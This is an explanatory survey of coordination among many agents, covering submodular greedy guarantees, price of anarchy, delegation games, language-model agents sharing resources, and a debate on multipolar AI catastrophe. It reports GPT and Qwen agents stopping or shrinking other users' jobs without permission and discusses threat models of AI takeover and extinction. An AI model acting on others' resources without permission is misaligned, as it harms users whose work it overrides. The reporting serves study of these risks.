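In a large group, telling every agent about every earlier choice can take too long. *Distributed Online Submodular Maximization under Communication Delays* (2026) reports that when agents take turns and pass their choices along a network, the delay grows with the square or even the cube of the number of agents. Agents could avoid some of this delay by choosing after hearing from only a few of the others.

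The guarantee weakens when agents cannot see earlier choices. Suppose a third agent, which can cover a or a new site c, joins the two-site example and chooses second. The agent that can cover only a chooses last. If the second agent cannot see the first one's choice, both may pick a, and the group covers only one of the three sites. If it can see that choice, it picks c, and the group covers at least two.

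Grimsman and colleagues prove a general version. If k is the size of the largest set of agents in which nobody sees anybody else's choice, the guarantee is roughly 1/(k + 1) of the optimum. The exact result uses a fractional version of k, written α*, and places the guarantee between 1/(α* + 1) and 1/α*. If none of the n agents sees another's choice, each takes its own most valuable action. The group then gets at least the value of the best single action, and the optimum is at most n times that, so the guarantee is 1/n.

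A designer with a limited number of links should split the agents into groups of equal or nearly equal size and let each agent see all earlier choices in its group. For ten agents, this gives the following guarantees.

| Groups | Links needed | Guaranteed share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 45 | 1/2 |
| Two groups of five | 20 | 1/3 |
| One group of four, two of three | 12 | 1/4 |
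| Five pairs | 5 | 1/6 |
| Ten separate agents | 0 | 1/10 |

Extra links are often wasted. With anything from 12 to 19 links, the best possible guarantee stays at 1/4.

Choosing the right information to pass on helps more. In *Strategic Information Sharing in Greedy Submodular Maximization*, Grimsman, Hespanha and Marden let each group tell all later groups about just one of its members' choices. If the group fixes in advance whose choice to report, the guarantee does not improve, because the choice that matters may be somebody else's. If it reports the choice that added most to W, the guarantee for five pairs rises from 1/6 to about 34%. The guarantee stays above 1/3 however many pairs there are, whereas without these messages it falls towards zero as their number grows.

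Agents can also avoid choosing one after another in a long queue if they keep adjusting their choices and exchanging information with their neighbours. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* cites a result that such agents can come as close as they like to half of the optimum on any connected network, though they need many rounds of messages.

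### Actions that pay only together

All these guarantees assume diminishing returns. Suppose instead that two agents can each help lift a heavy beam or sweep the floor. Lifting is worth 10 if both do it and nothing if only one does, while sweeping is worth 1 per agent. Under greedy choice, the first agent sweeps, because lifting alone would add 0 and sweeping adds 1. The second agent then sweeps for the same reason. The group gets 2 instead of 10, and it would still get 2 if lifting the beam were worth a million.

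Dutta and colleagues describe the submodularity ratio, which measures how far a problem departs from diminishing returns. It divides the total that several actions add separately by what they add together, and takes the lowest value. The ratio is 1 if W is submodular and 0 in the beam example, where two actions that add nothing separately add 10 together. When all agents choose from the same list, the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 1 − e⁻ʳ of the optimum, where r is the ratio. This is 63% for r = 1, 39% for r = 0.5 and 0% for r = 0.

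To find the plan that lifts the beam, a planner only has to consider pairs of actions as well as single ones, not every joint plan. But if an action helps only when five or ten agents join in, the number of combinations grows quickly, and the planner needs some idea of which ones are worth checking. Agents that talk before they act could also agree to lift, so the failure comes from evaluating one action at a time, whether a planner or the agents do it.

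### Local peaks and divided search

Agents that can revise their choices may still get stuck, as when the learners in the Climb Game settled for a payoff of 7 instead of 11. Researchers who study firms often picture this as a landscape. Each combination of decisions is a location, its height is the firm's performance, and the firm searches by moving to nearby locations. If the decisions hardly affect one another, the landscape has a single peak and any uphill path leads there. The more the decisions interact, the more lower peaks there are where the firm can get stuck.

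Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated firms searching such landscapes after a change in their environment. Centralised firms made all decisions for the firm as a whole, decentralised firms let two divisions decide independently, and temporarily decentralised firms began with independent divisions and later reunited them. When interactions ran throughout the firm, the temporarily decentralised firms performed best in the long run.

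In a small invented example of how that can happen, two divisions can each keep or change their current method. The table gives the result for division 1, then division 2, then the total.

| | Division 2 keeps | Division 2 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Division 1 keeps | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Division 1 changes | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

A head office that tries one change at a time and accepts only changes that raise the total will never leave the top left cell. If each division looks only at its own result, division 1 changes and the total falls to 3. This cuts division 2's result to 0, so division 2 changes too, and the total rises to 6.

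Independent divisions can also make things worse. Suppose the bottom right cell were 1 + 1 = 2. The divisions would make the same two changes and get stuck at 2, since either one would drop to 0 if it changed back alone. A head office that then took over would reverse one change, raising the total to 3, and then the other, returning it to 4. So a period of independence followed by central control ends at 6 in the first version and back at the original 4 in the second.

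Siggelkow and Levinthal also find that the period of independence lowers the firm's performance in the short run, and that its best length tends to grow with the amount of interaction. Dividing decisions in a way that creates unnecessary dependencies between divisions can help, even when a clean split is available. This works mainly when the decisions within each division are complicated, presumably because the extra disturbance keeps each division from settling too early.

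*Balancing Search and Stability* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2003) simulates firms in which a hierarchy reviews proposals from below. The simulations vary how the firm groups decisions into departments, whether it rewards managers for their department's results or the whole firm's, and how much information managers can handle. A firm has to search widely enough to find good combinations of decisions and then stick with them. Features that widen the search therefore tend to be more useful alongside features that stabilise the firm, so it is hard to judge a strong hierarchy without knowing the rest of the design.

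Independent divisions help in these simulations only because the head offices search imperfectly, as real ones do, and can stop at a small peak.

### The best move now and the best sequence

The greedy algorithm can also fail over time, even when one controller decides for everyone. A clear example is the Parrondo games, a pair of games named after the physicist Juan Parrondo. In game A, a player wins or loses one euro on the toss of a fair coin. In game B, the chance of winning is 1 in 10 if the player's money is a multiple of three, and 3 in 4 otherwise. A player who sticks to either game breaks even in the long run, but one who alternates between them in the right pattern makes money. If the odds in both games are slightly worse, a player loses money on either game alone but can still win with many alternating patterns.

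A player who can choose freely does best by playing A when her money is a multiple of three and B otherwise. She gains 0.324 euros per turn on average. The players don't affect one another, so if each followed this rule, all of them would earn that much.

*Collective decision making and paradoxical games* (Parrondo, Dinis and colleagues, 2014) adds the restriction that, on each turn, the whole group must play the same game. Some players would then prefer game A and others game B. The figures below are for a very large group and fair versions of both games.

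| How the group chooses its game | Average gain per player per turn |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, each player voting for her own best game | 0 |
| Best purely random mix of A and B | 0.026 |
| One player decides, following her own best rule | 0.046 for the others, 0.324 for her |
| Whichever game earns the group most this turn | 0.068 |
| Best repeating sequence, ABABB | 0.076 |

Game B earns the group money as long as fewer than 5/13 of the players (about 38%) have an amount of money that is a multiple of three. But playing B repeatedly pushes that share up to 5/13, where the average gain is zero. Playing A earns nothing but brings the share back down towards one third, so B makes money again. Under majority voting, the group would switch to A only if at least half the players wanted it. The share never gets that high in a large group, so the group keeps playing B and stops making money.

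The other players gain more when a single player decides than when the majority does, even though she ignores them. Her own money keeps passing through multiples of three, so she keeps switching to A, and her pattern of switches happens to benefit the others more than a random one would. Rotating the role, or always giving it to the poorest player until she becomes the richest, spreads the money more evenly but leaves the group's average gain unchanged.

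The majority rule's failure is weak support for having one person in charge, because the rule fails only through having the wrong threshold. In groups of 10 and 100 players, switching to A when about 36% of the players wanted it beat even the best repeating sequence, because the group could respond to chance variations in the players' money. Parrondo and colleagues varied how much of the group voted. With a threshold close to the best one, the average gain was highest when everybody voted, so the group did better with more information as long as it used that information well.

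Choosing the best game for each turn does 90% as well as the best sequence in the table, but that result depends on the details of the games. In *Optimal strategies in collective Parrondo games*, Dinis and Parrondo let only a random part of the group play each turn, so the share of players whose money is a multiple of three changes more slowly. When half the group played, a controller that always picked the more profitable game chose B forty times in a row before switching to A. With 67.5% of the group playing and slightly unfavourable odds, the same controller could get stuck on B permanently and steadily lost money, while alternating in a fixed pattern or even choosing at random made money. The controller lost because it looked only one turn ahead, even though it was perfectly aligned and knew how much money every player had.

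Dinis and Parrondo show the same effect in a model without randomness, in which a factory's productivity falls while it runs and recovers while it rests. A manager who runs the factory whenever productivity is above zero will run it all the time. If productivity starts at 1 and wears out over about one unit of time, total output never exceeds 1. The best plan is to switch the factory on and off quickly to hold productivity at one half, which yields 0.25 per unit of time indefinitely. Shortly before the factory closes, the manager should run it without a break, because there is no longer any reason to preserve its productivity.

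Finding such a plan requires backward induction, which means working out the best decision on the last turn, then the best decision on the turn before it, and so on. *The best sequence for Parrondo games* (2014) uses this method to find the best sequence for the original one-player games. The method needs a model of how each action changes later options, which neither a greedy controller nor a group of greedy agents has.

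## What is lost when agents with different aims act without a controller?

The greedy agents in the previous section all wanted the same thing. When agents want different things, each may know the best joint plan and still refuse to play its part. The resulting loss can range from zero to nearly all of the possible welfare, depending on how much an agent harms the others for each unit it gains and whether the agents can make agreements that hold.

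### The worst and the best equilibrium

The price of anarchy measures this loss as the ratio of the outcome at the worst Nash equilibrium to the outcome under the best joint plan. The price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead. Both ratios are at least 1 when the outcome is a cost, such as delay, and at most 1 when it is a payoff. In either case, a ratio further from 1 means a greater loss.

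In the Climb Game, for example, the two agents can settle at a payoff of 11 or 7. If we ignore equilibria in which agents choose at random, the price of stability is 11/11 = 1 and the price of anarchy is 7/11, or about 64%. When the price of stability is 1, a controller only has to announce the best plan, because no agent gains by deviating from it alone. Otherwise, someone has to enforce the plan.

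The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example of such a loss in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers can get from one town to another by a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it never takes longer than the wide one. Every driver therefore picks the narrow road, and the average trip takes 1 minute.

A planner would minimise the total delay, x²/1000 + (1000 − x), by sending 500 drivers along each road. The total is then 250 + 500 = 750 minutes, or 0.75 minutes per driver. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75 = 4/3.

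The drivers lose time because each ignores the delay they cause to others. When x drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver spends about x/1000 minutes there and adds about the same amount to the others' combined delay. In this example the planner can help some drivers without hurting any, since the 500 on the wide road still take 1 minute and the other 500 take half a minute. But the plan is not an equilibrium, because any driver on the wide road could halve their trip by switching. The price of stability is therefore also 4/3, and the plan needs enforcement or something like a toll, which a later section covers.

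### When the loss has a limit

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any road network, however complicated, as long as there are many small drivers and each road's delay is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. The proof is short. Let f be the number of drivers on a road at equilibrium, g the number under the best plan, and c(x) = ax + b the delay on that road. Write C for the total delay, and sum over all roads:

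C(f) = Σ f·c(f) ≤ Σ g·c(f), because at equilibrium every driver already takes a quickest route, given the current delays.

Σ g·c(f) ≤ C(g) + ¼C(f), because f·g ≤ g² + f²/4 for any two numbers.

So ¾C(f) ≤ C(g), and the equilibrium delay is at most 4/3 of the best possible delay. Similar limits hold on average even if the drivers don't reach equilibrium exactly, as long as no driver would have done noticeably better over many trips by always taking one fixed route.

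Even within this limit, giving separate agents more options can leave all of them worse off. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has one stretch that takes 45 minutes and one that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time opens between the two stretches that slow with traffic. Every driver ends up using both, and the trip takes 80 minutes. A planner would send only 500 drivers over the shortcut, for an average of 64.7 minutes, so even perfect planning would save only about 0.3 minutes per driver compared with having no shortcut.

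The loss grows when congestion sets in more suddenly. The table shows Pigou's example with only the narrow road changed. At equilibrium, all 1,000 drivers still use that road and each take 1 minute.

| Delay on the narrow road | Drivers a planner sends there | Average delay when planned | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/1000 | 500 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| (x/1000)² | 577 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| (x/1000)⁴ | 669 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
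| (x/1000)¹⁰ | 787 | 0.28 | 3.51 |
| (x/1000)¹⁰⁰ | 955 | 0.05 | 18.3 |

If delay on the narrow road rises very sharply at a threshold, a planner can keep traffic just below it by sending a few drivers the long way round. The price of anarchy is bounded for any fixed power in the delay formula, but it grows without limit as the power increases.

The price of anarchy is also higher when single users are large enough to change the delays, as a haulage firm might be. When delays are proportional to traffic, it is at most 2.5 for large users of equal size and about 2.62 for large users of different sizes. With equal sizes, the delay in the best equilibrium is at most 1.6 times the optimum. When delays grow with the eighth power of traffic, the price of anarchy is at most about 3.1 with many small drivers, but it can exceed a million with large users of different sizes.

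Some games have no limit on how much can be lost. Suppose two agents each get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect, and the pair gets 2 instead of 198. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Sourbut and colleagues use to prove that loyal agents can lose almost everything. Each agent here reduces the other's payoff by 99 to gain 1, whereas a driver in Pigou's example adds only about as much to the others' total travel time as the driver's own trip takes.

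### Choosing what the agents want

Someone who builds a team of robots can limit the loss in advance by choosing what each robot tries to maximise. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study this for agents that each pick a site to cover. Welfare is the total value of the covered sites, so a second agent at the same site adds nothing. Each agent knows only its own options, their values and how many agents are at each of them. Before knowing the sites or the agents, the designer has to choose one rule for what share of a site's value an agent receives when others are there too.

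Giving every agent W itself as its objective guarantees only half of the optimum. In the two-site example from the previous section, suppose agent 1 is at a and agent 2, which can cover only a, does nothing. W is then 1. Agent 2 would add nothing by joining a, and agent 1 would add nothing by moving to b, so neither has a reason to move first, even though both share the group's objective and the best plan scores 2.

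Rewarding agents for choosing the same site gets them out of this trap. If two agents at the same site each receive half its value, agent 2 joins agent 1 at a to earn 0.5. Agent 1 now earns 0.5 there, so it moves to b, where it earns 1, and the pair reaches the best plan.

In other cases, the same rule keeps the agents from reaching the best plan. Suppose agent 1 can cover only a, and agent 2 can cover either a or a site d worth 0.49. The best plan covers both sites and scores 1.49. But agent 2 earns 0.5 by joining agent 1 at a and only 0.49 at d, so it chooses a and W is 1. This is the only equilibrium, and it reaches 67% of the best score.

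Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that no reward rule of this kind avoids the trade-off. The percentages below are guarantees that hold for every coverage problem of this type.

| What the agents know | Priority of the rule | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own sites and who shares them | Keep the best plan stable | At most 50% | 100% |
| Their own sites and who shares them | Raise the worst case | 63% | 63% |
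| Also, roughly, the value of the best uncovered site | Both | 63% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 1/e, the same guarantee as the best fast central planner. Agents with little information can match it if their rewards are well chosen, but they lose the assurance that they will stay at the best plan if they find it. With one extra piece of information about the whole system, they can have both. All these guarantees apply only once the agents reach an equilibrium, which can take many rounds.

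Making agents care more about the group does not always improve the outcome. Researchers have found that when individual road users are large enough to noticeably affect congestion, the worst equilibrium can get worse as users give more weight to other people's delays. This is because an unselfish user may stay on a bad route to avoid slowing others down.

### Agents that serve different people

Payoff design doesn't help when the agents belong to different people who each want their own interests served. Sourbut and colleagues call this a delegation game, in which each agent acts for one principal, the person whose interests it is supposed to serve, and the principals take no actions themselves. Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe what can go wrong.

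| Measure | What 1 means | What 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has the same preferences as its principal | It has exactly opposite preferences |
| Individual capability | The agent makes the best reply to what the others do | It may make the worst one |
| Collective alignment | All agents have the same preferences | Their payoffs cancel out |
| Collective capability | The agents reach the best joint plan | They do no better than the worst equilibrium |

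Sourbut and colleagues rescale each payoff function so that its units don't affect comparisons between preferences. Individual alignment is then 1 minus half the distance between the agent's rescaled function and its principal's. Collective alignment is based on the distance between each agent's rescaled function and one that represents the group's welfare.

The two self-driving cars show how the collective measures differ. The equilibrium gives W = 6 and the best plan gives 8. Collective capability is the share of this coordination gain that agents obtain without a controller. If the cars took different roads on half of all days, W would average 7, and their collective capability would be (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.5. If each car could somehow have the motorway to itself, W would be 12. The gap between 8 and 12 comes from the conflict between their aims, so even a controller can't close it.

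Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principals' loss, compared with their best joint plan. It adds up four parts:

- a part that grows with each agent's misalignment with its own principal
- the welfare that agents lose through individual mistakes
- the gap between the best plan and the worst equilibrium, multiplied by 1 minus collective capability
- a remainder for agents that weigh their principals' interests unequally

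The remainder can matter even if every agent is perfectly loyal and competent. Suppose two agents agree to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but the first counts the same benefit as ten times larger than the second does. They will accept a large loss for the second agent's principal in exchange for a small gain for the first's. Neither principal could then do better without the other doing worse, but the principals' total may be well below the maximum. The second part can also be large, since in some games a tiny tolerance for error is enough to move everyone from the best outcome to nearly the worst.

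Agents with nearly the same aims can still lose a lot. Sourbut and colleagues show this with a game called the Traveller's Dilemma. In its usual form, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. It pays both owners the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds 2 dollars for the owner who claimed less and deducts 2 from the other. If both claim 100, both get 100. But either could claim 99 and get 101. The other would then prefer 98, and so on down to 2, the only equilibrium, where the pair gets 4 dollars in total instead of 200.

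The owners' payoffs never differ by more than 4 dollars, so they mostly like and dislike the same outcomes. As the range of possible claims grows, their collective alignment approaches 1, and their loss approaches the full amount they could have had. This result depends on agents that follow the reasoning to its end and cannot commit to a claim. If both agents could bind themselves to claiming 100, they would avoid the loss.

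Extreme cases like this may be rare. In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each, the principals' welfare rose steadily with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability because coordination is fairly easy in small games. In practice, it would be hard to tell how close a group is to trouble. Sourbut and colleagues estimated alignment well from a sample of outcomes, but capability was much harder to estimate because agents that always play the same way never show what else they could have achieved.

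### AI agents that share a resource

Agents that share a common-pool resource face the same kind of conflict repeatedly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions use a pasture and a river.

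If the agents together take 50 tons a month, each lands 120 tons over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each lands 20. Seven of the models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged between 20.0 and 20.5 per agent. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of its 15 runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o averaged 66 per agent, just over half of what a planner could get.

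Agents that could talk overused the resource 21% less, and most of their talk was negotiation. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did also helped. Piatti and colleagues then took a group of four GPT-4o agents that had fished together for three months and added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. The average catch fell from 66 to 34.8. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs. In some runs, the original four talked the newcomer into taking less. A later section covers experiments that put elected and fixed leaders in charge of the same fishery.

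These models are now far out of date, but newer ones have failed in a similar way. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds and could not communicate. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service running and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone.

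The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full. The agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it per round, and the experiment varied only how fast it regrew. When the peak regrowth was at least 11 kilowatt-hours per round, all three models kept the reserve healthy. When it was 9.17, the reserve ran almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. Agents could have avoided this by switching off flexible appliances or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Instead, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 21% more than the peak regrowth. Over 93% of the resulting shortfall in supply came in the second half of the run.

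Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that a planner under the same rules would sustain the reserve. A second calculation showed that four purely self-interested agents would sustain it too if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would drain it at 90%. So the conflict of aims does not explain the failure by itself. The models behaved as if they were impatient, though they may have planned badly or not understood how the reserve regrows. With more reasoning effort, Gemini came much closer to preserving the reserve, while GPT and Grok did not improve. Because the planner was a calculation, not a language model, it is unclear whether one of these models would have done better in charge of all four households.

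### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* tests that comparison directly. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users want something from a shared resource that cannot satisfy all of them. Either one agent, the coordinator, serves every user, or each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. The four settings are:

- **Computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a budget that is too small for all of them.
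- **Merge queue.** Four programmers want their code fixed and added to a shared project before a deadline, and there isn't time for everyone's.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. Success means that the patient gets a slot in time and the person who lost it gets a new one.
- **Group order.** Friends share a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them makes a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

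The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the others show how often the agents succeeded.

| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 71.1% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 88.7% |
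| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 70.2% | 84.6% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| Group order | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

Coordinators also outperformed separate agents when other models were used. In the clinic with scattered facts, separate agents running GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for a coordinator running the same model. The success rates for separate agents and the coordinator were 44.9% and 70.2% with GPT-5.6-terra, and 67.9% and 76.3% with Qwen3.8-max.

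The coordinator made all the decisions and saw every user's request in one place, and the remedies tested help separate the effects of these two advantages. With the computing budget, the main problem was that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 beat the coordinator.

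The GPT and Qwen agents settled priorities by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Scoring runs only by total value would reward this interference and ignore any loss to the users whose jobs were affected.

In the group orders, authority made little difference. The friend's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached it. When failed cases were rerun, letting only a lead agent place the order fixed 47.4% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 45.5% when nothing was changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1%.

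The clinic agents failed mostly because of their instructions. Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients on a later day to avoid displacing anyone. After the researchers told all agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call, success across all the clinic scenarios rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators had reached 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions. Opus 5's separate agents did better when they could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), presumably because they could still read one another's patient notes.

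The gaps in the table therefore overstate what a controller adds in three of the four settings, because simpler changes closed much or all of the gap. In the merge queue, Opus 5's agents matched the performance of agents with a controller once someone told them the order of priority. But each change worked because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong, and agents that meet by chance on a shared platform may have no one to set rules for them.

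### Could loyal systems cause a catastrophe together?

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, argues that interactions among agents could lead to human extinction even if no single agent is in control. In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and any company that refuses falls behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, faster than regulators can follow. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies still serve people. Production eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

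Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate to avoid falling behind, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if people swap places at the front or someone wanders off and catches up. If competition drives the process, aligning or shutting down one company's system will not stop it. Critch recommends work on bargaining and on reducing competitive pressure, alongside work on aligning individual systems.

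Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the systems in the story seem plainly misaligned. An aligned company would also automate, trade and grow, but it would do so to benefit its shareholders. Christiano asked why such a company would not spend its wealth on keeping them alive, and why an aligned chief executive would not warn the board about where things were heading. If the companies could not agree to stop, he wanted to know what caused that bargaining failure, since every party, including the machines, would want to avoid the outcome.

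Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, each board tells its automated chief executive to check in less often because check-ins slow the company down, though the system may warn that this will make its decisions worse. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach a deal. Small imperfections also compound, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano responded that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they want is a central example of misalignment, and is what alignment research tries to prevent.

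Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about words, but also about how strong competition is. Christiano thought looking after humans would cost so little that companies which did so would hardly fall behind. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose about half of their share of world wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives a loss of only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch thought the costs of coordinating would be much higher, especially early on, when a culture focused only on efficiency could gain an edge before anyone noticed.

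Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a few governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time to make a deal. He thought most of the risk would be removed if each system were reasonably well aligned with its user. Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that such a race between cultures would cause extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

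The delegation-game results support Critch on the logic, because they prove that perfectly loyal agents can jointly lose almost everything. But the proofs assume that agents cannot make binding agreements, and Critch and Christiano disagree about whether advanced systems could make them. Christiano's objection seems strong against the slow story, in which owners, governments and machines all have years to notice the danger and an overwhelming reason to act. It is weaker against fast conflicts. One commenter described military systems that make automatic threats, with commanders who wrongly trust the systems' judgement. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to get such a role should foresee the risk. The agents in *Worse Together* failed to coordinate over lunch orders, so agents that are loyal to their users are not automatically good at cooperating. This supports Critch only modestly,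 since those agents had little at stake and often needed only a short instruction to do better.

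## Should a well-meaning controller decide when only its subordinates know the facts?

A controller can prevent the losses that arise when subordinates act separately only if it knows enough to pick a better plan. Often only the subordinates know the relevant facts. If they also care more about their own part than about the whole, they have a reason to slant their reports. A well-meaning controller should still decide when its subordinates are strongly biased and their decisions have to fit together. When the biases are small, or the decisions hardly affect one another, the group usually does better if the subordinates decide.

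### Two divisions and a headquarters

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model a firm with two divisions. They might be the regional branches of a multinational company, which earn more if each product suits local tastes but save money if the products are alike. Each division has a local condition, θ₁ or θ₂, which only its own manager observes, and a decision to make, d₁ or d₂. The conditions are independent of each other and average zero. The divisions' losses are

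division 1: (d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

division 2: (d₂ − θ₂)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The first term is the loss from a poor fit with local conditions, and the second is the loss from a mismatch between the decisions. The coordination weight δ sets how much a mismatch matters. Welfare W is highest when the total loss is lowest.

Each manager gives a weight λ to her own division's loss and 1 − λ to the other's. At λ = ½ she shares the firm's aim, and at λ = 1 she cares only about her own division. Headquarters weighs both divisions equally but observes neither division's condition. Under centralised control, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralised control, each manager sends the other one message, and then both decide at the same time. Nobody can prove that a report is true, and headquarters cannot promise in advance how it will respond to one. Economists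 call this kind of communication cheap talk.

### A worked case

Suppose θ₁ = +1, θ₂ = −1 and δ = 1, and each manager cares only about her own division.

A fully informed controller would choose opposite decisions, x and −x, because the divisions are mirror images. The total loss is then 2(1 − x)² + 2(2x)², which is lowest at x = 0.2.

If self-interested managers know both conditions, each picks the midpoint between her own condition and the other's decision. So d₁ = (1 + d₂)/2 and d₂ = (−1 + d₁)/2, which gives d₁ = ⅓ and d₂ = −⅓.

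A controller who knows only that the conditions average zero sets both decisions to 0.

| Who decides | d₁ | d₂ | Loss from poor fit | Loss from mismatch | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed controller | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| Self-interested managers who know both conditions | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Controller who knows only the averages | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

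The managers' decisions stay too far apart because neither manager considers how a mismatch harms the other division. The uninformed controller makes the decisions match exactly, but the shared choice suits nobody.

The uninformed controller falls further behind the other two arrangements when the conditions agree. If both are +1, the other two set both decisions to 1 and lose nothing, while the uninformed controller still loses 2. If each condition is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the other two lose 0.80 and 0.89 on average, and the uninformed controller loses 2.00.

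This comparison is too generous to the managers, because it gives them all the information and the controller none. Managers who know only their own conditions and never talk would choose +0.5 or −0.5 and lose 1.50 on average. They would still do better than a controller who receives no reports, but real controllers do receive them. The result therefore depends on how much the managers reveal, and to whom.

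### Why reports become vague

Suppose manager 1 has a condition of 1 and headquarters believes whatever she reports. If she tells the truth, headquarters will on average set d₁ to 0.6 and d₂ to 0.4, and her division loses 0.20. If she claims 1.5, the decisions are 0.9 and 0.6, and her division loses only 0.10. She wouldn't claim much more than 1.5, because the two decisions would then differ too much.

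Headquarters can work this out too, so it discounts her claim, and only a rough range remains credible, not an exact figure. Suppose conditions can lie anywhere between −100 and 100. With δ = 1 and fully self-interested managers, headquarters can learn that a condition lies between 27 and 100, or between 7 and 27, or between 2 and 7, and so on down to zero, with matching ranges on the negative side. A manager whose condition is exactly 27 would like headquarters to believe it is 40. If she reports the range above 27, headquarters will estimate about 63, and if she reports the range below, it will estimate about 17. These estimates are equally far from 40, so she gains nothing by reporting the higher range.

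Managers' reports become vaguer as their bias towards their own division grows. When they put 60% of the weight on their own division, the ranges they can credibly report for positive conditions are 50 to 100, 25 to 50, 12.5 to 25 and so on. Fully self-interested managers can credibly report only much wider ranges.

The two managers tell each other even less. A self-interested manager whose condition is 1 would like the other manager to believe that the condition is 3. The other manager would then choose a decision of 1 on average, so the first could also choose 1 and get a perfect fit and a perfect match. The credible ranges between the divisions are therefore 10 to 100, 1 to 10 and so on.

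### Why coordination helps one conversation and hurts the other

As coordination becomes more important, headquarters moves both decisions further towards the middle, whatever the managers report, so each manager has to exaggerate more to get a decision that suits her division. When the managers report to each other instead, they have less need to exaggerate as coordination becomes more important, because each has more need to match the other's decision and so adjusts more readily to what she hears.

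The formulas in Alonso and colleagues' model show both effects. The table is for fully self-interested managers. Its last two columns show how much of the uncertainty about a condition remains after the report, measured by average squared error.

| Coordination weight δ | Belief a manager at 1 wants headquarters to hold | Belief she wants the other manager to hold | Uncertainty left at headquarters | Uncertainty left between managers |
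|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 12 | 2.7% | 23.4% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 10.0% | 18.2% |
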